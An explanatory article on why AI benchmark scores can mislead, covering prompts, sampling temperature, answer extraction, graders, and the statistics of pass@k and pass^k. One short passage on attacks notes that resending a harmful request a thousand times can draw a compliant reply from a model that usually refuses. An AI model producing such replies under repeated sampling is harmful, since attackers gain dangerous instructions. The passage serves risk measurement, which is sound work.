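# Why AI benchmark scores can mislead as measures of capability: metric choice, answer format, pass@k and preference rates

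## What goes into a benchmark score

An AI benchmark is a standard test made up of a set of tasks and a rule for scoring a model's answers. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to the "bench mark", a groove that land surveyors used as a reference point for heights. Companies now publish benchmark scores when they release a model, researchers use them to track progress, and the EU's AI Act makes them a factor in deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk.

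Two competent teams can run the same model on the same benchmark and get scores many points apart, because each team makes a series of choices that the benchmark's name does not specify. Even so, people usually read the score as a fact about the model. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, likens benchmarks to measuring sticks. The comparison holds only in part, since two people who measure a table with the same ruler will agree closely.

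Five tests recur in the research on this problem:

- MMLU: multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects.
- MATH-500: 500 competition mathematics problems from a larger collection called MATH, each with a short final answer.
- AIME: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a yearly contest for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
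- HumanEval: 164 short Python programming problems that come with unit tests, small programs that check whether a piece of code behaves correctly.
- SWE-bench: real issues from 12 open-source Python projects, which the model must fix by changing the project's code. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 that software engineers screened for faults.

### The chain from model to score

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each, is about as simple as a modern benchmark gets. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, uses it in *Why benchmarking is hard* to show how many choices a tester still has to make. The questions and options are always the same, but the prompt, the full text that the model receives, varies. OpenAI's simple-evals library tells the model to think step by step and to finish with a line reading "Answer:" and a letter. OpenAI's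 gpt-oss code requires only that the final answer be one of the four letters, and a library from the research group EleutherAI includes no instruction about the form of the answer.

A benchmark score also depends on the sampling settings. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next word or word fragment from a list of weighted possibilities, so the same prompt can produce different outputs, each called a sample. (Some writers, including Epoch AI, also use "sample" for a test question.) Temperature controls how varied the samples are. Near zero, the model almost always takes the most likely continuation, and at higher values it takes unlikely ones more often. The default temperature is 0 in EleutherAI's library (for models reached through a provider's interface), 0.5 in simple-evals and 1.0 in the gpt-oss code. According to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026),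 guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government-backed AI testing bodies, even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical outputs, because the way a provider batches requests can alter the result.

The output may run to pages of reasoning, so a program called the answer extractor has to find the final answer before it can be graded. For GPQA-Diamond, the extractor is typically a search pattern that matches a string such as "Answer: C". If a model reasons its way to C but writes "so the third option is right", a strict pattern finds nothing to grade. The model has failed at format compliance, which means writing the answer in the form or place that the test requires. Base models, which have been trained only to continue text and not yet to follow instructions or reason, have particular trouble with this.

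The grader decides whether the answer is right. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) used three kinds of grader: unit tests for code, a check of the final answer for MATH-500, and a check of the chosen option for a multiple-choice test. Grading by hand would have been impractical, since the study typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Where no program can recognise a correct answer, evaluators may use a model judge, a second language model that grades the output. Epoch AI warns that the choice of judge can have a sizable effect on the score.

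Last, a metric turns the graded outputs into a number. Exact match, for instance, gives credit only if the whole answer equals the reference answer. Evaluators most commonly mark each sample 1 or 0, average over the samples for each task, then average over tasks. This estimates pass@1, the average chance that a single sample is correct. Evaluators can also take a majority vote among several samples and grade only the winning answer. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, OpenAI's AIME scores used a vote over 64 samples for o1 but over 8 for the later o3. The difference between those scores may therefore partly reflect the change in procedure.

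Tests of agents, which are models that work in a loop with tools such as a command line, also need a scaffold, the software that runs the loop. Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that the group's own results rose significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded its scaffold, its test environments and its limits on how much text a model may process. The set of problems can also differ between evaluators. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 problems because 16 do not work reliably on its machines, and OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5.

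Changing the prompt and temperature doesn't affect GPQA-Diamond scores very much. When Epoch AI tried different settings with a gpt-oss model, the averages ranged from 74% to 80%. Chance could account for a spread of that size, because the benchmark has only 198 questions and one standard error is about 3 points. But *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* argues that a score is a joint outcome of the model and the evaluation pipeline. On MatSciBench, one of the engineering benchmarks in that work, OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 74% to 38% when the researchers took away its tools. Losing a calculation tool deprives a model of a means of answering the question, which rewording the question doesn't do to a strong model.

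Published scores seldom come with enough detail for a reader to reconstruct these choices. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces the claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on "MATH" to one metric on one part of MATH-500, within a composite from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In the paper's collection of about 100,000 results, 96.5% of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score.

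### One question, ten answers

A constructed example shows how much the last few steps can change a score. Suppose an evaluator asks a model for 17 × 24 ten times, at a temperature above zero, and tells it to end with a line reading "Answer:" and the number. Four outputs end with "Answer: 408", which is correct. Two more give 408 in an ordinary sentence, with no answer line. The remaining four follow the format but give wrong answers: 398 twice, 418 once and 308 once.

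| Scoring rule | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy (right, and in the requested format) | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Lenient accuracy (right, in any form) | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| At least one right in ten | yes | 100% |
| All ten right | no | 0% |
| Majority vote | 408 wins | correct |

Every row uses the same ten texts, and each score applies its rule correctly. The relevant score depends on how the answer will be used. A billing program that reads only the last line gets a correct number 40% of the time, while a person who reads the whole reply gets one 60% of the time. Someone with a calculator could check all ten replies and keep a correct one, so the 100% score is relevant to that person. The calculator serves as a verifier, a check that can pick out a correct sample. The majority vote reaches 408 without a verifier, but it takes ten runs of the model to produce one answer.

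With a single question, the rules "at least one right" and "all right" can only give 0 or 100%. Averaged over all the tasks in a benchmark, they become pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, and pass^k, the chance that all k are correct. Both then fall between 0 and 100%, and in a table they look like ordinary accuracies. NAAIMES therefore tells evaluators to choose the rule that fits what they mean to measure and to document their choice.

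### Three claims that rest on the same number

A score of 60% can be evidence that this system got this result on this test, that the model can do this kind of task, or that it will do so reliably in use. These claims need different amounts of support.

A claim about a benchmark result requires little more than an accurate record. It describes the whole system, including the prompt, the tools and the answer extractor, and it covers only the questions in the test, though readers often want to know about more than those. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the larger population of similar questions. The best estimates of the two may be nearly the same, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is more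 uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a selection from that population. Two models can therefore show a statistically significant difference in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond without showing one in generalized accuracy.

A claim that a model is capable of a kind of task has to include the conditions under which the model can do it. The model in the example can produce 408 if it has ten attempts and someone checks them, and in a single attempt it produces 408 more often than not. Neither means that a user can depend on the model.

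Average accuracy does not show how reliable a model is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. The paper measures consistency by running each task several times, computing (2p − 1)² from the task's success rate p, and averaging over tasks. The result is 1 when every task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when every task succeeds half the time. For 17 × 24, p is 0.6 and the consistency is 0.04. If a second model faces ten different sums and always gets the same six right and the other four wrong, its accuracy is also 60%, but its consistency is 1, and a user could learn which sums not to give it.

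NIST found a milder version of this contrast in real results. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one about reading small tables and the other about judging whether arguments are valid. When given the same question repeatedly, the models answered more consistently on the tables than on the arguments.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two agent benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability with equal weights. Because different weights would give a different score, they advise users to look at the separate measures relevant to their own case.

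### Whether a test measures what its name says

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is named for. A construct is an abstract quality, such as mathematical reasoning, that nobody can observe directly. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) contrast it with a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular linear algebra textbook. They regard success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems as reasonable evidence that a system can answer the textbook's questions, but weak evidence that it matches a human expert in mathematical reasoning. They treat validity as a property of a claim and its evidence together, so a test that fails to support a sweeping claim may still support a narrower one.

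One way to check whether benchmarks measure the capabilities they are named for is to compare how they rank models. Two reasoning benchmarks should produce similar rankings, and each should agree less with a benchmark of, say, factual knowledge. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this check to 56 benchmarks and reports that rankings agree about as strongly across different named capabilities as within the same one. The names may therefore not reflect real differences in what the benchmarks measure. Alternatively, the capabilities may be distinct but improve together, since a developer that trains a better model usually makes it better at many things at once. Rankings alone cannot show which explanation is right. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats capabilities as hidden quantities, estimates them from many benchmark scores,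 and tests how well the estimates predict scores on benchmarks of a different kind. Its model predicted those scores better than models based on scaling laws, the formulas that relate performance to a model's size and training.

A benchmark score can understate or overstate a capability, and SWE-bench Verified has done both. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a model can fix the problem correctly and still fail. Another task's tests need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 solved this task, and its written reasoning included details from the software's release notes, which suggests it was trained on the material.

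A benchmark score can also understate a model's ability for reasons unrelated to the task. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at the command line, as many as 6% of tasks failed because of errors in the computing infrastructure, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Another cause is poor elicitation, the search for prompts and settings that bring out what a model can do. NAAIMES warns that too little elicitation leaves abilities hidden, while tuning the prompt on the same questions used for the final score inflates the result. It recommends tuning on one part of the questions and reporting results only on another.

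### How researchers isolate one part of the chain

To find out how much one choice changes a score, researchers hold other parts of the evaluation fixed. In mathematical arguments, they fix the chance of success on each task and calculate how pass@k changes as the number of samples grows. When they re-score stored outputs, they change only the metric or the answer extractor. When they test the effect of the prompt, required format or run settings, they keep the same trained model and questions but let the outputs vary. To compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, here meaning training that rewards it for correct answers, they keep the test and its settings the same. In studies of judgement, they can show the same pair of outputs to different judges, human or machine, or to the same judge in a different order. Auditors examine a published benchmark for faults in its questions,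 reference answers and grading.

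## How pass@k depends on the number of samples

Suppose a model has a fixed chance p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The model fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass@k is the average of this probability over a benchmark's tasks. The score rises with k even though the model stays the same. How fast it rises depends on how the model's chances of success vary from task to task, so one model can lead at k = 1 and another at k = 10.

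### From program search to Codex

Pass@k comes from research on writing programs automatically. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system to translate pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in ordinary English, into C++. The system drew up to 100 candidate translations for each line and tried combinations of them, most probable first, until a program compiled and passed a set of public tests. The main metric was "success rate at B", the share of programs that the system got right within B trials. The success rate rose from 25.6% when the system used only the top translation of each line to 44.7% when it searched for up to 100 trials.

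This differed from today's pass@k in two ways. The trials were not independent samples, because the system worked down a ranked list. The system also had to submit a single final program, which was selected using public tests and then evaluated on both those and hidden tests.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) credited the metric to Kulal and colleagues, called it pass@k and applied it to repeated sampling. They wrote the HumanEval problems to test Codex, a 12-billion-parameter GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem, and 70.2% with 100 samples per problem when only one had to pass the unit tests. The same tests pick out the correct sample and grade it, so Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as choosing the best of k samples with an oracle that knows the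 tests in advance.

The best temperature also depended on k. For a smaller Codex model with 679 million parameters, pass@1 was highest at a temperature of 0.2 and pass@100 at 0.8. At a low temperature, a model tends to solve a given task either almost every time or almost never. A higher temperature lowers pass@1 by making successes less reliable. But it can also give the model a small chance of solving tasks it would otherwise always fail, and a hundred attempts can turn that chance into a success. A table that lists a model's best pass@1 beside its best pass@100 may therefore combine results from two different temperatures.

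### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of samples

An evaluator never sees p, only how many samples were correct. The obvious procedure is to draw k samples per task and record whether any of them passes, but the result varies a lot from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead drew n = 200 samples per task, counted the c correct ones, and used the formula

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

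where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain only failures. If 2 of 10 samples are correct and k is 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 groups of five, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them consist entirely of failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.778. When fewer than k samples failed, every group contains a success and the estimate is 1.

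The formula is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. Any particular group of k different samples consists of k independent attempts, so all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The formula averages over all such groups, which does not change the expected value. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the same explanation in terms of subsets, and Chen and colleagues prove the result algebraically.

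Putting the observed success rate c/n straight into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives an estimate that is too low on average. For the same ten samples, this "plug-in" estimate is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.672. It is equivalent to drawing the group of five with replacement, so the same failed sample can be drawn more than once, leaving fewer distinct samples that could succeed.

The bias appears only when the estimates are averaged over repeated experiments. Suppose p is 0.2, so the true pass@5 is 0.672. With exactly 2 successes in 10 samples, the plug-in estimate is right and the unbiased one is too high. But the number of successes varies from one experiment to the next. The unbiased estimate averages 0.672 over all possible counts, weighted by their probabilities, while the plug-in estimate averages 0.594.

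The plug-in estimator's downward bias shrinks as n grows, so a laboratory that draws more samples will tend to report a higher score for the same model. Chen and colleagues found that some bias remained even when n was more than five times k.

A worse mistake, described by Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Pass@k*, is to set n to the number of unit tests run on one program instead of the number of programs sampled. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests has failed the task, but it then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 1.000. Tests run on one program are not independent attempts at writing it. Jiang and colleagues call this error current practice, but they measured its size on synthetic data in their own benchmark. Their corrected metric, "reliability@k", is ordinary pass@k with the right n, so despite its name it still gives credit for one success in k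 attempts.

### Why average accuracy does not determine pass@k

Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems that Codex had a 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 probability (p) of solving with a single sample. Applying 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ to each reveals where the gains from extra samples come from.

| Chance on one sample | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 84% | about 100% |
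| 0.005 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Average (pass@k) | 36% | 63% | 80% |

Most of the increase in pass@k between k = 1 and k = 10 comes from the middle problem. Between k = 10 and k = 100, about two thirds of the increase comes from the hardest one.

Pass@10 for the three problems is 63%, but calculating it from the 36% average, as 1 − (1 − 0.36)¹⁰, gives 99%. That calculation assumes the model has a 36% chance of solving each problem, which isn't true of any of the three. Extra samples do little for a problem that the model already solves 90% of the time, and ten samples are too few for one that it solves once in 200. Converting the average this way overestimates pass@k whenever k is greater than 1 and the tasks are not all equally hard for the model.

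The error is just as large on the whole benchmark. Codex's pass@1 of 28.8% would convert to a pass@10 of 97%, but Chen and colleagues measured 46.8%. To compare a model reported at k = 1 with one reported at k = 10, a reader needs the results for each task, or at least both models' scores at the same k.

### How two models can change places

In a hypothetical example, model A always solves half the tasks in a benchmark and never solves the rest, while model B solves each task 30% of the time. The table also gives pass^k, the chance that all k samples are correct.

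| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@k, model A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| pass@k, model B | 30% | 51% | 83% | 97% |
| pass^k, model A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| pass^k, model B | 30% | 9% | 0.2% | under 0.001% |

B overtakes A on pass@k at two samples, while A's lead on pass^k widens as k grows. Both rankings are valid. B is the better choice for someone who can check answers easily and wants as many tasks solved as possible, and A is better for someone who needs the first answer to be right.

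*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models as agents on 25 banking tasks, in which a simulated manager supplies information, approves payments and sometimes changes the instructions. Each model attempted each task eight times.

| Model | Average success | Tasks solved at least once in 8 | Tasks solved all 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 22 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 19 | 1 |
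| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 18 | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 14 | 5 |

The order of the models by tasks solved at least once is the reverse of their order by tasks solved all eight times. Grok and Gemini each succeeded in 73 of 200 attempts, but Grok solved three more tasks at least once. However, the test had only 25 tasks, and Rupawalla found the differences in average success between the four models inconclusive. Grok also played the simulated manager for every model, which may have affected the results. The reversal disappeared on another 25 tasks without a manager, where Sol tied with Grok for the most tasks solved at least once (20) and had the most solved all eight times (8).

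### When every attempt has to succeed

A company whose agent changes flight bookings cannot let it try eight times and keep the best attempt, because each attempt may alter a real booking. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k for such tasks in *τ-bench*. In their benchmark, an agent talks to a customer played by another language model and must follow a shop's or airline's written rules. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent has told the customer everything required.

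The unbiased estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. The plug-in estimate, (c/n)ᵏ, is too high on average because drawing with replacement can pick the same success repeatedly and miss a failure. If an agent solves a task in 19 of 20 trials, the plug-in estimate of pass^20 is 36% and the unbiased estimate is 0.

On the shop tasks, Yao and colleagues measured a pass^k of about 61% at k = 1 and about 25% at k = 8 for GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models. If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. That 2% is the chance that eight customers with randomly chosen requests would all have got the right result. Pass^8 describes eight repetitions of the same request, so it can make an agent look more dependable than it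 would be over a day's varied work. Pass^8 also reflects variation from outside the agent, because the simulated customer words things differently each time.

More recent models still score much lower when they have to succeed repeatedly. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims. Claude Opus 5 fell from 66.5% at pass@1 to 47.5% at pass^20, and Kimi-K3 fell from 57.4% to 17.6%, so the gap between them grew from 9 points to 30. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B scored 51.7% at pass@1, 89% at pass@20 and 11% at pass^20, so someone could make it look strong or weak by choosing which figure to quote.

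Other agent benchmarks give similar results. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model's pass^k on the shop tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, fell from 81.6% at k = 1 to 56.1% at k = 4. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, added bank support tasks that require an agent to find information in about 700 documents. The best models succeeded about 25.5% of the time on a single attempt, and their reliability fell sharply over repeated trials.

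Comparing pass^k with pass@k shows whether a model's failures are erratic or systematic. If the two are equal, the model either solved a given task on every attempt or failed it on every attempt. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, reports equal pass@3 and pass^3 for GPT-6-astra on one class of tasks. On another class, 11 of the 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero.

Pass@k and pass^k are easy to confuse. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) introduces pass^k correctly but then gives GPT-4o's τ-bench result as "61% pass@1 but 25% pass@8". Pass@k cannot fall as k grows, so the 25% figure must be pass^8.

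### What a large k rewards

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) defines Cover@τ as the share of tasks that a model solves with probability at least τ, and proves that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all τ between 0 and 1.

The proof needs only a little calculus. For one task, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ is zero when p is zero, and its slope at any point τ is k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹. Adding up the slope from 0 to p gives back the value at p. A task with success chance p therefore contributes the weight k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ at every τ up to p, and nothing beyond it. At each τ, the share of tasks that contribute is G(τ), so averaging over the tasks gives

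pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ G(τ) dτ

The weights add up to 1. At k = 1 they are the same for every τ, and the formula gives ordinary average accuracy. As k grows, they concentrate near τ = 0. The share of the weight below τ = 0.05 is 40% at k = 10 and 99.4% at k = 100. Pass@100 is therefore close to the share of tasks that the model solves at least occasionally, and a task it solves 10% of the time counts almost as much as one it solves 90% of the time. For pass^k, the same steps give the weight kτᵏ⁻¹, which concentrates near τ = 1 as k grows.

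The identity also explains the reversal between models A and B. B's G(τ) is 1 up to τ = 0.3 and 0 beyond it, while A's is one half throughout, so B gains on A as k grows and the weight moves towards τ = 0. Dragoi and colleagues show that if one model's G(τ) is at least as high as another's at every τ, its pass@k is at least as high for every k, so two models can change order on pass@k only if their G(τ) curves cross.

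Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, points out in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* that a 20-sided die that "passes" on one face has a pass@100 of 99.4%. He calls the metric "exponentially forgiving" and notes that people who use agents are not forgiving, because a user who gets one good result in ten tries concludes that the product is junk.

Rare successes can be real solutions, but when answers are short, some will be lucky guesses. Random guessing among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries. Dragoi and colleagues tested a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 samples per problem, the model they started from reached a pass@k of 100%, but random guessing among 30 values would reach 97% at k = 100. AIME answers are harder to guess, since picking whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random gives a pass@100 of only about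 10%. However, language models do not guess uniformly, and a model that has narrowed the answer down to a few plausible values will do much better than that without a valid solution.

A computer program is less likely to succeed by luck, because a HumanEval solution has to pass 7.7 tests on average. But metrics like pass@k still become less informative when the budget is large enough. *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020) observed, before the term pass@k existed, that differences between search methods shrink as the budget grows, because an unlimited brute-force search eventually finds the right program. It therefore proposed reporting how much extra budget the weaker method needs to match the stronger one.

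Pass@k approaches 100% as k grows only if the model has some chance of solving every task. In Kulal and colleagues' system, 44.8% of the programs in one test set had a line for which none of the 100 candidate translations was correct, so even an unlimited search over these candidates could have solved at most 55.2% of the programs.

Some researchers treat pass@k at a large k as the limit of a model's abilities, and *LOGIGEN* calls it an indicator of the "upper bound". But pass@k measures the current model under the current settings. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* notes that it neither predicts nor bounds what the model could do after more training, which matters in the dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities.

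### Predicting pass@k beyond the samples taken

The unbiased formula needs at least k samples for every task, so it cannot estimate pass@1,000 from 50 samples per task. Researchers have instead tried to extend the curve from smaller values of k. According to *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), the usual method is to plot pass@k against k on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line and continue it. A straight line on these axes represents a power law, in which multiplying k by a given factor always multiplies the result by a fixed factor.

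The power law again comes from the mixture of easy and hard tasks. The chance of failing any single task falls exponentially with k, but the average across tasks can fall more slowly. Suppose a model's chance of success on a task, p, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the benchmark. The chance that all k samples fail, (1 − p)ᵏ, then averages 1/(k + 1), so pass@k is 50% at k = 1, 90% at k = 9 and 99% at k = 99. Ten times as many samples leave roughly a tenth as many failures. The model solves most of the easy tasks within a few samples, so the remaining failures come from harder and harder tasks as k grows. At large k, the shape of the curve depends almost entirely on how many tasks have success chances close to zero.

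Kazdan and colleagues find several faults in the straight-line method. The points on the plot come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. Some benchmarks may not follow a power law at all. Others may follow one only at values of k beyond the evaluator's budget, so the evaluator fits the line to an early part of the curve, which later bends.

Their alternative is to estimate how difficulty varies across the tasks. They assume that the success chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and choose the curve that makes the observed counts of successes most likely. They then predict pass@k for any k by averaging 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over that distribution. They also use more of their samples on the hardest tasks, since pass@1,000 is almost the same whether an easy task has a 25% or a 75% chance of success per sample.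 Using between 1 and 100 samples per problem, they predicted pass@k for k between 10 and 1,000 and checked the results against 10,000 separate samples per problem. Their predictions were consistently more accurate than those of earlier methods. The benefit of concentrating on hard tasks was clear on some of their synthetic data but difficult to isolate on real data.

The method assumes every task has some chance of success, so its predictions approach 100% as k grows. If a benchmark contains impossible tasks, for example because their tests are faulty, the prediction will be too high at large enough k. A limited sample can't settle whether a task is impossible. A model that fails 100 out of 100 attempts may have no chance of success, but a model with a 3% chance per attempt would also fail all 100 about one time in 20. The method also assumes the attempts are independent, so it doesn't apply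 to an agent that reads the error message from one attempt before starting the next.

### Whether pass@k gives unstable rankings

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, argue that evaluators should stop using pass@k to rank models. They ran 11 models 80 times on each of four mathematics tests: AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and two university-run contests for school students, HMMT and BrUMO. They then counted the trials each metric needed before its ranking of the models matched a reference ranking and kept matching it. On HMMT, this took 44 trials on average with their own metric and about 70 with the best version of pass@k. On BrUMO, it took 27 and 49. On AIME 2025, even their own metric did not reliably reach a stable match within 80 trials.

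Hariri and colleagues' metric, Bayes@N, first assumes that every success rate is equally likely, then updates that assumption with the results. For a question with c correct answers in N trials, the estimate is (c + 1)/(N + 2), and the metric averages these estimates over the questions. They prove that this always ranks models in the same order as plain average accuracy, which is pass@1. Any ranking advantage Bayes@N has over pass@k for larger k is therefore one that pass@1 shares. The Bayesian method also provides a range of uncertainty around each score, a rule against declaring a winner when the ranges overlap, and a way to handle grades other than right and wrong.

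The comparison favors metrics that agree with pass@1, because its reference ranking uses average accuracy over all 80 trials. With unlimited samples, pass@8 would rank model B ahead of model A every time, but the result would count as a failure to converge. Some of the slow convergence may therefore occur because pass@k measures something different from average accuracy. A fairer test would compare the pass@8 ranking from a few trials with the pass@8 ranking from a great many.

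Their simulation, which replaced the models with biased coins whose success rates they had set, supports the claim better. All the metrics eventually produced the same ranking, so a difference in what they measure cannot explain why pass@k reached it more slowly. The formula suggests why pass@k is noisier. With n = 10 and k = 5, the first success on a task raises the estimated pass@5 from 0 to 0.5, but the estimated pass@1 by only 0.1. A sixth success adds 0.1 to pass@1 and almost nothing to pass@5. Pass@k thus depends heavily on one or two lucky samples on hard tasks, and a contest with a few dozen questions has few such tasks.

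Average accuracy can also need many trials to rank models correctly. Two of the simulated models had true success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%. After 80 trials, average accuracy ranked them correctly 84% of the time, and it took 199 trials to reach about 95%.

Pass@k needs more samples than pass@1 to give a stable ranking. An evaluator who wants to know how often a single answer is right should use pass@1 anyway. If the intended use allows k attempts, the evaluator should deal with the extra noise by drawing more samples, not by switching to pass@1, which measures something different.

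### Where one success is enough

Pass@k is a suitable metric when there is a way to recognise a correct answer and failed attempts do no harm. Proof checking is the clearest example. If a model writes 100 attempted proofs and the checker accepts one, the theorem is proved, and the other 99 attempts have only used computing time. Brooker, who criticises pass@k, accepts it where tasks are simple, evaluators are reliable and no person has to sort through the failures.

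Pass@k also suits the study of attacks. An attacker seeking dangerous instructions can send a model the same request a thousand times, needs only one reply that complies, and can often tell which one it is. A model that refuses 99.9% of the time looks safe on one attempt, but over 1,000 independent attempts it has a 63% chance of complying at least once. Kazdan and colleagues developed their predictions partly for such risks, because companies serve far more requests than they can test.

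Without a verifier, most of the gain from drawing more samples disappears. Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, a version of Codex that they had trained further on correct standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one sample, and 77.5% with 100 samples per problem and the unit tests to choose among them. When they instead chose the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability per token (a word or part of a word), it solved 44.5%. For a third of the problems, this method missed a correct program that was among the samples.

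Even a modest verifier can help a great deal. Chen and colleagues also tested Codex on APPS, a set of programming problems whose statements include three worked examples. On the introductory problems, a single sample was correct 4.1% of the time. When they drew 1,000 samples and kept only those that reproduced the three examples, a sample from the remainder was correct 22.8% of the time. A real user could apply the same filter, since the examples come with the problem. Pass@1000, which requires an oracle, was only slightly higher, at 25.0%.

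A verifier that makes mistakes is more dangerous when k is large. For example, a model might write a correct program once in 200 samples, and the available tests might accept every correct program but also 1% of the wrong ones. With enough samples, some program will almost certainly pass. But about two wrong programs will pass for every correct one, so the first program to pass will be correct only about a third of the time, however many samples the model draws. A benchmark that uses the same tests to choose the program and to grade it would count all of these programs as successes. In 2019, Kulal and colleagues guarded against this by requiring programs that passed the public tests to pass hidden tests too.

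## Scoring the same outputs with a different metric

Pass@k and pass^k can rank two models in opposite orders from the same samples. Researchers can compare any two metrics by re-scoring stored outputs, and any difference between the scores then comes from the metric.

The best-known use of this design concerns "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. Jason Wei and colleagues defined them in 2022 as abilities that larger models have but smaller models lack, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict them. If such jumps are real, a larger model could have a dangerous skill that its developer did not expect. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the reported jumps probably came from the researchers' choice of metric.

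### How a smooth improvement can look like a jump

A language model learns to predict the next token, and its loss measures how badly it does so. The loss on one token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Average loss tends to fall smoothly as models get larger. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate this with a power law, loss = (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative. Solving for p gives p = exp(−(N/c)^α), which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows.

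Now suppose that an answer is L tokens long and that the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact match requires all L tokens to be right, so the model scores about p^L. The arithmetic is the same as for pass^k, with tokens in place of attempts. Edit distance instead counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the reference answer. If the output has the right length and its only errors are wrong tokens, the average distance is about L(1 − p). For an answer of five tokens:

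| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Exact match (p⁵) | Average edit distance, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

Each of the two steps from the first row to the third raises p by the same amount and removes exactly one error from the average answer. Exact match rises by 14 points on the first step and 42 on the second.

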